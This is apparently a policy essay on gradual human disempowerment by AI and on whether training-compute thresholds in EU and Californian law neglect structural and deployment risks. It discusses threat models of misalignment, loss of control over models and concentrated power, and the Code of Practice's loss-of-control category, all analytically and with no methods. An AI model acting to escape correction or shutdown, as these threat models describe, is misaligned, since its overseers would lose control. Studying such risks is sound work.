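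Gradual disempowerment does not require a dangerous training run. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims handlers with an AI model, a tax office replaces its inspectors and a newspaper replaces its reporters. Each model may be safe by any test a regulator could apply, because the harm comes from thousands of separate decisions to use such models. An official who checks large training runs would find nothing wrong. But running enough AI systems to automate most of an economy would take an enormous amount of compute, so the argument is stronger against relying on rules about training than against chip policies in general.

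The argument is theoretical, and evidence about individual users doesn't test it directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use that two of the same researchers co-authored, looks for "situational" disempowerment, in which relying on a chatbot leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. It treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem. A chatbot could mislead many of its users while institutions still needed their work.

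### The remedies in the paper

Kulveit and his co-authors group possible remedies into four kinds:

- measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output;
- limiting AI's influence, by reserving some decisions for people, restricting AI ownership of assets or taxing the revenue AI generates;
- strengthening people's influence, through faster and more representative democratic processes or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests;
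- learning how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems working for human ends, which would need a good deal of basic research.

None of the four relies on compute. Most of the proposals are deployment rules or institutional remedies. The paper concedes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and limits on AI would mean giving up some of its benefits, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade them.

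Kulveit and colleagues also observe that other work on AI risk mostly concerns deliberate misuse and sudden takeover by misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They add that aligning individual systems isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. They are claiming that this risk is neglected, but they don't say that chip controls or work on takeover have taken money or staff from structural work, so a critic who cites them as evidence of displacement misreads them.

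### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws more explicit conclusions for governance. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe, by which she means human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. On the decisive route, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically through the actions of a superintelligent system. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

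Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, and its figures are not forecasts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and faked media and mass surveillance have destroyed public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe their governments begin to riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

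Kasirzadeh's scenario needs a trigger, whereas the one in Kulveit's paper doesn't. This affects what compute governance could do. Kasirzadeh's trigger is a cyberattack, and in the background small laboratories are using AI to design pathogens. Supporters of compute controls hope to prevent this sort of misuse. A successful control might stop the attack, but it would leave society just as vulnerable to the next shock.

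She recommends a different kind of governance for each route. For decisive risks, she wants central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two in a tiered framework, and she wants researchers to give "equal attention" to how social harms build up. Compute oversight would fit easily into the central tier. Her complaint is again that slow risks are neglected, and she wants to add work on them without giving up work on sudden ones. She doesn't discuss who would pay for both tiers. Work on one tier could still displace work on the other if they had to share a small pool of qualified staff.

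Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. One is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. The other is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that recognising the complexity helps researchers decide what to monitor. This reply is only partly convincing, because regulators also need to know how much unemployment or distrust is too much, and she leaves setting those limits to later work. A training-compute threshold, by contrast, is a number that officials can write into law today, which may explain part of the neglect of structural risk.

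### Visible crises and slow dangers

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) does make a displacement claim. Sahoo imagines a world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argues that policy myopia, the neglect of slow dangers in favour of visible crises, would be the main cause of gradual disempowerment there, through three mechanisms.

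He calls the first salience capture. AI systems that choose what people see will favour whatever holds their attention, so sudden, emotional events will look more urgent than slow ones. Institutions will then spend money on what is visible, even when their own staff know that prevention would do more good. This leads to the second mechanism, a capacity cascade, in which each crisis uses up emergency funds and expert time. An economist who could have forecast a slow danger leaves after too many interruptions, and an analyst building a prevention programme moves to emergency response. Eventually the institution can no longer plan for the long term, and rebuilding that ability costs more than it is willing to pay. The third is value lock-in. AI systems that allocate resources keep applying the values people gave them at the start, and by the time people's values have changed, people can no longer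 correct the systems.

Sahoo supports this mainly with a mathematical model, whose central equation is

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αU(t))

Here C is people's capacity to challenge and change what AI systems recommend, and t is time in years. D is the share of decisions that institutions leave to AI without human deliberation. U is 1 when people's capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The constants δ and α set how fast delegation and disuse reduce capacity. D rises as crises become more salient and as capacity falls, so delegation and the loss of capacity reinforce each other. Sahoo takes his values for δ and α from research on outsourcing, privatisation and the fading of unused skills. If institutions delegated everything and people never used their capacity, it would fall by 17% a year under his baseline values and halve in under four years.

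| Scenario | δ | α | Largest possible yearly loss | Years until recovery becomes infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 5% | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 17% | 15–20 |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 30% | 8–12 |

Sahoo's equation has no term for hiring, training or reform, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, and the constants only affect how long the fall takes. Capacity falls past the point of no return in all three scenarios, and Sahoo considers his conclusion robust for that reason, but the equation guarantees this result. Salience is also an input, as Sahoo acknowledges in his list of limitations. The model shows what would follow if visible crises drove institutions to hand over more decisions, but it provides no evidence that they do.

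His only real data come from the US federal budget. By his count, spending on prevention, which includes preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 after adjusting for inflation. He also reports that prevention fell from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%, which can't be right, because $150 billion is less than 6% of the roughly $2.7 trillion the federal government spent in 2007.

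The percentages make more sense as shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. On that reading, crisis spending rose from about $24 billion to $85 billion while the total barely changed, which would look as if it had displaced prevention spending almost dollar for dollar. But Sahoo describes his two categories without listing the programmes in each, so readers can't check how he sorted them. The pattern also doesn't show that crises caused the fall in prevention, and the case covers one country's general budget, not AI specifically.

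Sahoo doesn't discuss compute governance, and his theory poorly fits the complaint that it crowds out structural work. A compute threshold is also preventive, so by his theory it should lose money to visible crises just as structural work does. His own example is biosecurity, which he expects governments to underfund while they pay for emergency responses to pandemics. Compute controls would gain resources only after a dramatic accident, when a government might tighten them in a hurry and take staff from elsewhere.

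One remedy he proposes, a constitutionally protected prevention budget that only a supermajority can change, would work against displacement whatever caused it. Extra spending on compute governance couldn't reduce the funding for structural risk if such a budget covered it.

### Whether the risk reduces to misalignment or concentrated power

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors, disputes that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. Davidson, who has also written about how a small group might use AI to seize power, argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control, whereas the paper predicts that everyone loses control.

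Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages. But he argues that some would still own capital, and could have AI systems invest it for them. Governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. People with money would still decide which cultural products succeeded. The leaders of the main AI powers and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of any danger to themselves. There would be only a few dozen of these leaders, so they could probably agree on a response. Davidson guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

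Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that the problem goes away. If it means that AI does roughly what its developer wants, he thinks people could still lose control, because a government's AI would serve the government as an institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. He pointed out that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, though the King has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit also doubted that rich consumers would keep culture in check, since culture shapes what consumers want, and anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can influence Elon Musk.

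Another reader objected to the royal example because English kings lost much of their power through violence or the threat of it. Charles I was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. The history supports Kulveit's point that rulers can keep formal power while losing real power, but it is poor evidence that this happens quietly.

A reply on Kulveit's behalf argued that people without wages would depend much more on the state to protect their property. A worker whose savings are stolen can keep earning, but someone who lives entirely on investments or a state pension could starve. The same reply noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Davidson answered that this would concentrate wealth among those who could invest, which is what he predicted.

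Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In it, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells them hard truths. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over control. Rival governments can't agree to stop, because neither will let the other inspect its AI closely enough to trust it. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the danger small compared with a deliberate seizure of power.

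A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly objects that corrigible AI systems, which let people correct them or shut them down, would solve the problem. Kulveit's question about whom an AI serves applies here too. A company's managers could have perfect control over their AI and still see no reason to employ anyone.

Davidson makes a good argument against treating the loss of power by all humans as the most likely outcome. The argument is much weaker as a case that structural risk needs no separate attention, because extreme concentration of power is itself a structural risk. If Davidson is right, compute governance and technical research may help with the part of the problem that comes from misalignment, but competition law, taxation and constitutional limits would still be needed for the rest.

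Davidson's notes also suggest that, because disempowerment would be gradual, most of the work should wait until people can see it happening and have better AI to help them. If so, it could be right to give structural risk only a small share of attention today. But people can respond later only if they still have enough influence, and the theory predicts that they will be losing it. Postponing work on remedies would be safer than postponing measurement, because people have to notice a gradual change before they can respond to it.

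### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kasirzadeh's paper and Kulveit's for describing only feedback that makes the danger worse. In his view, they treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers, when people have often organised against technological change. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI.

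Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and may absorb job losses more easily than the United States, while China's government can control deployment directly. Within a country, people whose incomes depend on AI could form a political bloc against those who have lost their jobs to it. He calls the most extreme possibility a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. Such a break might stop AI development, redirect it or fail.

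This is a fair criticism of any scenario that runs smoothly from today's trends to permanent loss of control. But Jedlička's examples show the limits of resistance. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit argues that AI will take away that kind of power. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-equipped security forces to contain any revolt. Resistance would therefore have to succeed while employers and governments still needed people. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and he doesn't estimate how likely an early interruption is.

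If a popular resistance movement does form, it would be more likely to demand labour protections than limits on training runs. In the message test described earlier, Americans responded far more strongly to warnings about jobs than to warnings about extinction.

### Krueger's proposal to remove the chips

People who worry about gradual disempowerment disagree about compute. Kasirzadeh would include central control of advanced AI in a larger system, while Sahoo leaves compute out. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal and a co-author of Kulveit's paper, goes much further than most supporters of compute governance and has proposed a treaty to dismantle the AI chip supply chain. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) ranks preventing extinction above all other efforts to make society resilient.

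Under the treaty, governments would shut down the factories that make the most advanced chips and get rid of the AI chips already in data centres. They would compensate the companies and pay people to hand over unrecorded chips. Most of the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, and Krueger thinks other countries might follow if the United States and China agreed. Governments might also have to monitor former industry workers, though he says this would fall far short of mass surveillance. He believes consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently.

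Krueger argues that stopping AI in this way is easier than regulating it. He sets domestic politics aside and considers a signed agreement between the United States and China. If the agreement allowed some uses of AI, each country would have to know where all the other's chips were, while factories kept making more. They would also have to agree on which computations to allow. They could permit existing models and ban further training, but developers can make an existing model more powerful by giving it better tools, and users can break a forbidden task into permitted requests. Safety tests wouldn't settle what to allow, because no known test proves that a system is safe and each country would favour tests that suited its own models.

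Finally, he argues that a country that abandoned the agreement could immediately start using its chips for forbidden purposes. It might need months to train a new model, but only days to adapt an old one. If the chips and factories were gone, rebuilding them would probably take years, which other countries could use to negotiate.

This is a strong argument that a ban would be easier to enforce than detailed rules, but it doesn't show that a ban would be easier to achieve. One reader pointed out that a country with incentives to break an agreement has the same incentives not to sign it. Krueger accepted that the line between politics and incentives is hard to draw. His working rule was to imagine that he could choose the policy but not control how people behaved afterwards, which leaves out the difficulty of getting any government to adopt it.

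Removing the chips would do more to limit gradual disempowerment than a training-compute threshold could. AI systems need chips to run as well as to train, so employers would lose many of the systems that could replace their staff, and institutions would still need people. Krueger also has a structural reason for preferring a ban to milder controls. He fears that if dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build every year, governments will gradually turn to mass surveillance to stop people from building it. His argument is a conflict claim against weaker forms of compute governance, though he supports a stronger form.

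The ban would still leave gaps, because companies could automate some jobs with smaller models that run on ordinary computers. Krueger acknowledges that governments might have to remove older hardware too, and that the plan becomes less effective as chips spread and models improve. More importantly, the treaty would only keep institutions from reaching the point where they no longer need people. It wouldn't change how they treat people after that point. A permanent ban would therefore address most of the structural concern, but it would have to survive every change of government in the countries that signed it. A temporary ban would postpone the problem, which might give governments time to adapt. If it lapsed after twenty years and they had changed nothing, employers would have the same reasons to replace people, and the four kinds of remedy in the paper Krueger co-wrote would be just as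 necessary.

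## What a training-compute threshold covers and leaves out

Training-compute thresholds are far milder than Krueger's treaty. A developer estimates how many operations went into training a model and takes on extra duties if the total exceeds the number in the law.

### From operations to duties

For a language model, a common approximation of training compute is

C = 6ND

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. In this formula, each token requires about six operations per parameter.

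Suppose two companies each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. Model A has 70 billion parameters and Model B has 400 billion.

Model A: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Model B: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Model A falls below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Model B is well above that threshold but uses about a third of the compute needed to fall under California's law, which starts at 10^26. With the same training data, a model would need about 111 billion parameters to cross the European threshold and 1.1 trillion to cross the Californian one.

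An outsider who knows what hardware a company used can get a similar figure from that. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, 4,000 of these chips would take about three months to reach 10^25 operations, and longer if they ran below full speed.

The EU also has a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Both hypothetical models meet these criteria, so both companies would have to publish a summary of their training data. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. Model B's developer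 would therefore also have to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A developer whose model is above the compute threshold may try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't present such a risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

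Suppose that Model A is cheap to run and becomes popular. A hundred million people use it, several insurers have it settle claims, and a tax authority has replaced most of its inspectors with it. Only a few thousand chemists use Model B. On the theory of gradual disempowerment, Model A is the greater worry, because institutions are using it to replace people. But the compute calculation for each model stays the same, because N and D are fixed when training ends and the formula has no term for the number of users, the sector they work in or how heavily they rely on the model.

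Heim and Koessler argue that compute tracks reach to some extent, because the more capable a model is, the more widely people use it and the more they depend on it. That is plausible when the best model is also the most popular one. But an employer who wants to automate routine claims processing has good reason to pick the cheapest model that does the job well enough, which may be a small one.

The European Commission could still bring Model A under the European rule by designating it. The criteria in an annex to the AI Act include a model's reach, which the Commission can judge by whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users or by its number of registered end users. The rule can therefore cover models below the compute threshold, but only if the Commission decides to use this power. User counts are also a poor measure of dependence, since a tax authority that had replaced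 all its inspectors with the model would count as one business user.

### Which risks a covered developer must assess

Once a model exceeds the training-compute threshold, the law's definition of risk determines which risks its developer has to look for. That definition could exclude structural risk even if the threshold covered every important model.

The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly. Under Article 3, such a risk may concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the law, mentions democratic processes, economic security, disinformation and discrimination. Mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power could fit under several of these headings.

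The same definition sets a much narrower condition, that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If an ordinary model can do a claims handler's job, the developer of a frontier model can argue that the loss of those jobs isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Structural harms often come from many organisations adopting technology that is no longer new, so this condition could exclude much of what critics worry about. The Act also has separate deployment rules for sensitive uses.

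The Commission appointed independent experts to turn these general duties into a Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory with a covered model to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
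- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For all other risks, the company lists those that might be systemic, considers their nature and causes, and decides which of them its model poses. It has to draw on examples in the Code, which include economic security, democratic processes, discrimination, public mental health and the concentration of power. The Code therefore takes some account of structural risk. But a company can consider the concentration of power, conclude that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk of that kind, and leave it out of the rest of the assessment, which it can't do with biological weapons.

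Two of the compulsory risks come close to gradual disempowerment but don't cover it. "Loss of control" refers to a model that people can't direct or switch off, whereas in the scenario Kulveit and his co-authors describe, each model may do exactly what its owner wants. Harmful manipulation overlaps with their account of culture and the state, particularly if a government uses AI to shape what citizens believe, but it wouldn't include a newspaper replacing its reporters with cheaper software.

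The Code also lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. Gradual disempowerment has several of them, since it would grow with the number of users, set off further harms and be hard to reverse. It lacks others, because it would be slow and wouldn't depend on a small number of people or events. These characteristics are only contributing factors, so a slow risk can still qualify. The bigger obstacle is that the Code requires a systemic risk to be specific to frontier capabilities.

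### What moved between drafts

The compulsory list was once broader. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* records six types of systemic risk in the first draft, including large-scale discrimination. In the European Commission's text of that draft, companies committed to draw on the list when assessing their models, and the drafters expected to revise it as science and society changed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, discrimination had moved to an optional list by the third draft, in March 2025.

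| Risk | First draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Named type | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Named type | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Named type | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Named type | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Named type | Not a separate compulsory risk | Partly covered by loss of control |
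| Large-scale discrimination | Named type | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Harm to democratic processes | Not one of the six types | Optional | Example to draw on |

Civil-society groups objected to the third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by requiring a causal link between frontier capabilities and each systemic risk. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify, and that companies could refuse to give businesses that build on their models any information about other risks.

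The complaint about a narrow reading is partly about the Act itself, because the drafters couldn't remove the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" from the legislation. The groups have a stronger case on discrimination, which Recital 110 names. The final Code partly addressed their concerns. The third draft had offered its optional risks for "potential consideration", while the final text says that signatories "will draw upon" its examples. Companies still choose which risks to assess in full.

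This history could be evidence of displacement, since discrimination, a social harm, lost its compulsory place on the list while four dangers linked to frontier models kept theirs. But the training-compute threshold stayed at 10^25 while the drafters shortened the list, and they could just as easily have added to the list without changing the threshold. Automated AI research, a typical concern of people who worry about frontier AI, also lost its separate entry, although much of it was kept under loss of control. The drafts therefore show that a focus on frontier capabilities narrowed the duties, but not that measuring compute did so or that discrimination had to be removed to make room for something else.

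The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter wanted it to apply narrowly. They had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and they asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. If the Commission agreed, a company would have even less reason to assess its model's effect on employment.

Making structural risk a fifth compulsory category would have some value. The Code already suggests studying risks through market analysis, surveys and interviews with affected people, and it requires companies to monitor their models' effects after release. Those methods could supply some of the measurements that Kulveit and his co-authors want if companies applied them to jobs or public administration. Remedies would be harder to include. The Code's safety measures include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse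 requests and limiting who can use it. A company can withhold a model, but it can't reform unemployment insurance or the tax system, and it earns money when customers use its model in place of staff.

### The defence of an imperfect proxy

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, call training compute an imperfect proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they don't claim that it measures harm to society. They favour it because a developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the law also tends to end up with a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts most small developers.

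Heim and Koessler conclude that a training-compute threshold should serve as an initial filter to identify models that regulators and developers ought to examine more closely. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safety measures it needs. A regulator might require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Heim and Koessler add that most requirements in a complete system of AI regulation shouldn't depend on training compute. They thought both the EU's rules and President Biden's executive order mostly followed this approach.

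On this view, the threshold can leave out Model A without being flawed, because a different law should deal with an insurer's use of AI, just as a speed limit for lorries doesn't have to cover food safety. This defends thresholds in principle, but it answers the charge of crowding out only where legislators have passed those other laws. Heim and Koessler themselves say that other regulation only partly addresses the dangers of low-compute models.

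Heim and Koessler also replied to Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. They accepted that these challenges were relevant but thought Hooker had misjudged what thresholds were for. The threat of obsolescence has proved serious. At the growth rate Sastry and colleagues reported, training compute rises tenfold in about 20 months. In 2025 the chairs of the EU drafting group wrote that the 10^25 threshold might have been right when it covered a handful of models, but that estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years. The threshold was still in the Act at the end of July 2026, although the Commission describes it as under review.

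It isn't clear whether a training-compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper computing and growing experience with models of a given size are reasons to raise it, since otherwise the law would burden more small companies whose models turn out to be fairly safe. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Training compute is a crude proxy that can identify models worth examining, but it is unlikely to meet that standard, especially for risks that depend on how people use a model.

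### Choosing a threshold to fit its purpose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned in 2024, contains the most detailed official comparison of alternatives. It describes four kinds of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When officials can know it | Models it would select |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Those of large organisations |
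| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Those that were expensive to train |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Those with a particular dangerous ability |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Those on which many people or firms depend |

Their main advice is to choose the measure that fits the rule's purpose. If a government worries about misuse, it should test for the relevant abilities. If it worries about large-scale disruption from AI adoption, a threshold based on impact may be appropriate. The EU already applies a similar threshold to online platforms, which face stricter rules once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. Bommasani and colleagues note that the type of use matters too, for instance when AI helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care.

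They say that training compute "should not be used alone", partly because it doesn't account for how a model spreads through the economy. They also point out that different kinds of model, such as text and image models, need very different amounts of compute. Much like Heim and Koessler, they think training compute may work best as a low-effort first screen.

Officials can't use measures of impact to impose duties that a developer should have met before or during training, and the developer of an open model, which anyone can download, may not know how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues also cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few complied. The same could happen with a user threshold if companies counted their own users. It could also happen with a compute threshold because, as Ansari observed, governments still rely on developers'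 figures.

For the two invented models, a law that used both measures would work better than a law that used only one. A compute threshold of 10^25 would cover Model B before release, and a threshold of, say, 50 million users would cover Model A some time after release. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with user numbers to cover the most widely used models. A legislature that adopts one kind of threshold therefore has no technical reason to reject the other, though it would have to pay for the extra monitoring.

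The Californian experts didn't examine how AI affects work because they understood the governor's request to concern frontier models. They left the subject for future collaboration. Some of the more than 60 submissions on their draft asked for a better understanding of AI's effects on the economy and employment. This is a small, clear case of neglect, because the terms of the request set the scope before anyone weighed one risk against another. It would be displacement only if the governor would otherwise have asked for a study of labour.

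### Capabilities gained outside training

A threshold on training compute is also based on the assumption that most of what a model can do comes from training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, a June 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this is becoming less true. Its co-authors include Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019.

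Part of the problem is deciding which compute to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks, usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after the main run could raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. An improvement of that size would make Model A perform like a model trained with 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. It could match models above the European threshold, and perhaps above the Californian one, while its official total barely changed.

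The AI Act suggests a broader count that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. That choice looks better now than it did in 2024. Goemans and colleagues report that later stages of training require much more compute since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If those stages added 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to Model A's total, the model would cross the EU threshold with the same number of parameters.

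Goemans and colleagues are mainly concerned with gains that no method of counting training compute would capture, and they describe three kinds that already matter.

Inference gains come from using more compute when a model runs. With one such technique, a model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. By using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent tests.

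Systems gains come from the software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Once someone works out how to build such a system, others can easily copy the design.

Asset gains come from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data or specialised equipment. Few organisations hold such assets, but a developer can't easily test what the model could do with them.

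All three weaken the threshold as protection against sudden catastrophe, the task it suits best. Diffusion bears more directly on structural risk. Goemans and colleagues use the term for the combined results of many people and organisations deploying AI systems that interact. If most banks relied on the same model, one subtle fault could affect them all, and automated traders could set off a chain of losses that no test of a single model would predict. Goemans and colleagues expect these effects to become more important as AI spreads, and consider them among the hardest to forecast because researchers struggle even to measure the present situation.

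Goemans and colleagues want to keep the existing regulation of models and add to it. They discuss rules for the companies that build powerful systems on top of models, for the organisations that develop and deploy AI, and for AI agents that act on someone's behalf. They also recommend making society more resilient to harms that regulators fail to prevent. Several of these proposals would apply to Model A because of what people had built with it or how they used it.

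Goemans and colleagues also propose that cloud companies monitor the compute customers use to run AI. This would still be compute governance, but it would track use much more closely than a count of training operations does. As an insurer or a tax office handed more work to AI, the compute it used to run AI would tend to rise, and totals for each sector could roughly indicate how much institutions had come to rely on AI. However, the proposal is meant to detect misuse, for example by noticing an unusual burst of computing from someone searching for security flaws. A steady, lawful replacement of staff wouldn't trigger that kind of alarm. Goemans and colleagues also warn of serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles, including customers' right to privacy.

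They consider two objections to widening regulation in this way. The first is that the underlying model still limits what clever software or extra running time can achieve, and many of the most impressive systems use frontier models. They reply that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the best results still require a frontier model. This supports keeping a compute threshold but relying on it less each year.

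The other objection is that regulators who take on too many new tasks too early will have too few resources for each. This reverses the crowding-out argument, since work beyond the frontier model would take staff and money from work on the model. Goemans and colleagues reply that waiting for the present approach to fail would leave governments unprepared. They don't estimate the cost of the additional work or say who would do it.

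## What happened to deployment rules where compute rules advanced

Goemans and colleagues considered the danger that wider regulation would take staff from the oversight of frontier models. Critics of compute governance fear the reverse, that work on compute leaves legislators with less time and will to regulate how people use AI. If the critics are right, there should be signs of it in California, the European Union and the US federal government, which have all adopted rules tied to compute and considered deployment rules.

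The most direct evidence that compute rules displace deployment rules would be a negotiation in which negotiators gave up a deployment rule to get a compute rule, or a statement from a participating legislator, official or lobbyist that the compute rule had kept the deployment rule from advancing. Timing is weaker evidence, because deployment rules that stall while compute rules advance may have been displaced, or may just face more opposition or take longer to prepare.

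If a legislature passed both kinds of rule in the same session, or a deployment rule failed for a documented reason unrelated to compute, that would be evidence against displacement. Deployment rules can also be delayed or fail where there is no compute rule to compete with. Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses of AI in 2024 without a compute threshold, and in 2025 its legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. A government that abandons both kinds of rule together is probably deregulating, which weakens deployment rules regardless of how much attention compute receives.

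### California's veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to developers of models that took a great deal of money and compute to train. They would have had to give their safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. The bill also covered companies that supply computing power and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. The state assembly passed it on 28 August 2024. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it.

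Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) contains two objections that critics of compute governance might have made. First, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Second, he objected that the bill would have imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

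The objection about false security is a forecast of displacement. It resembles the finding that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could choose a painless green-energy nudge. But Newsom didn't report that any deployment bill had suffered because of SB 1047. As evidence that California was already acting, he wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* mentions two that protect performers from deepfakes. It is therefore easier to argue that deployment rules displaced a compute rule in 2024 than the reverse.

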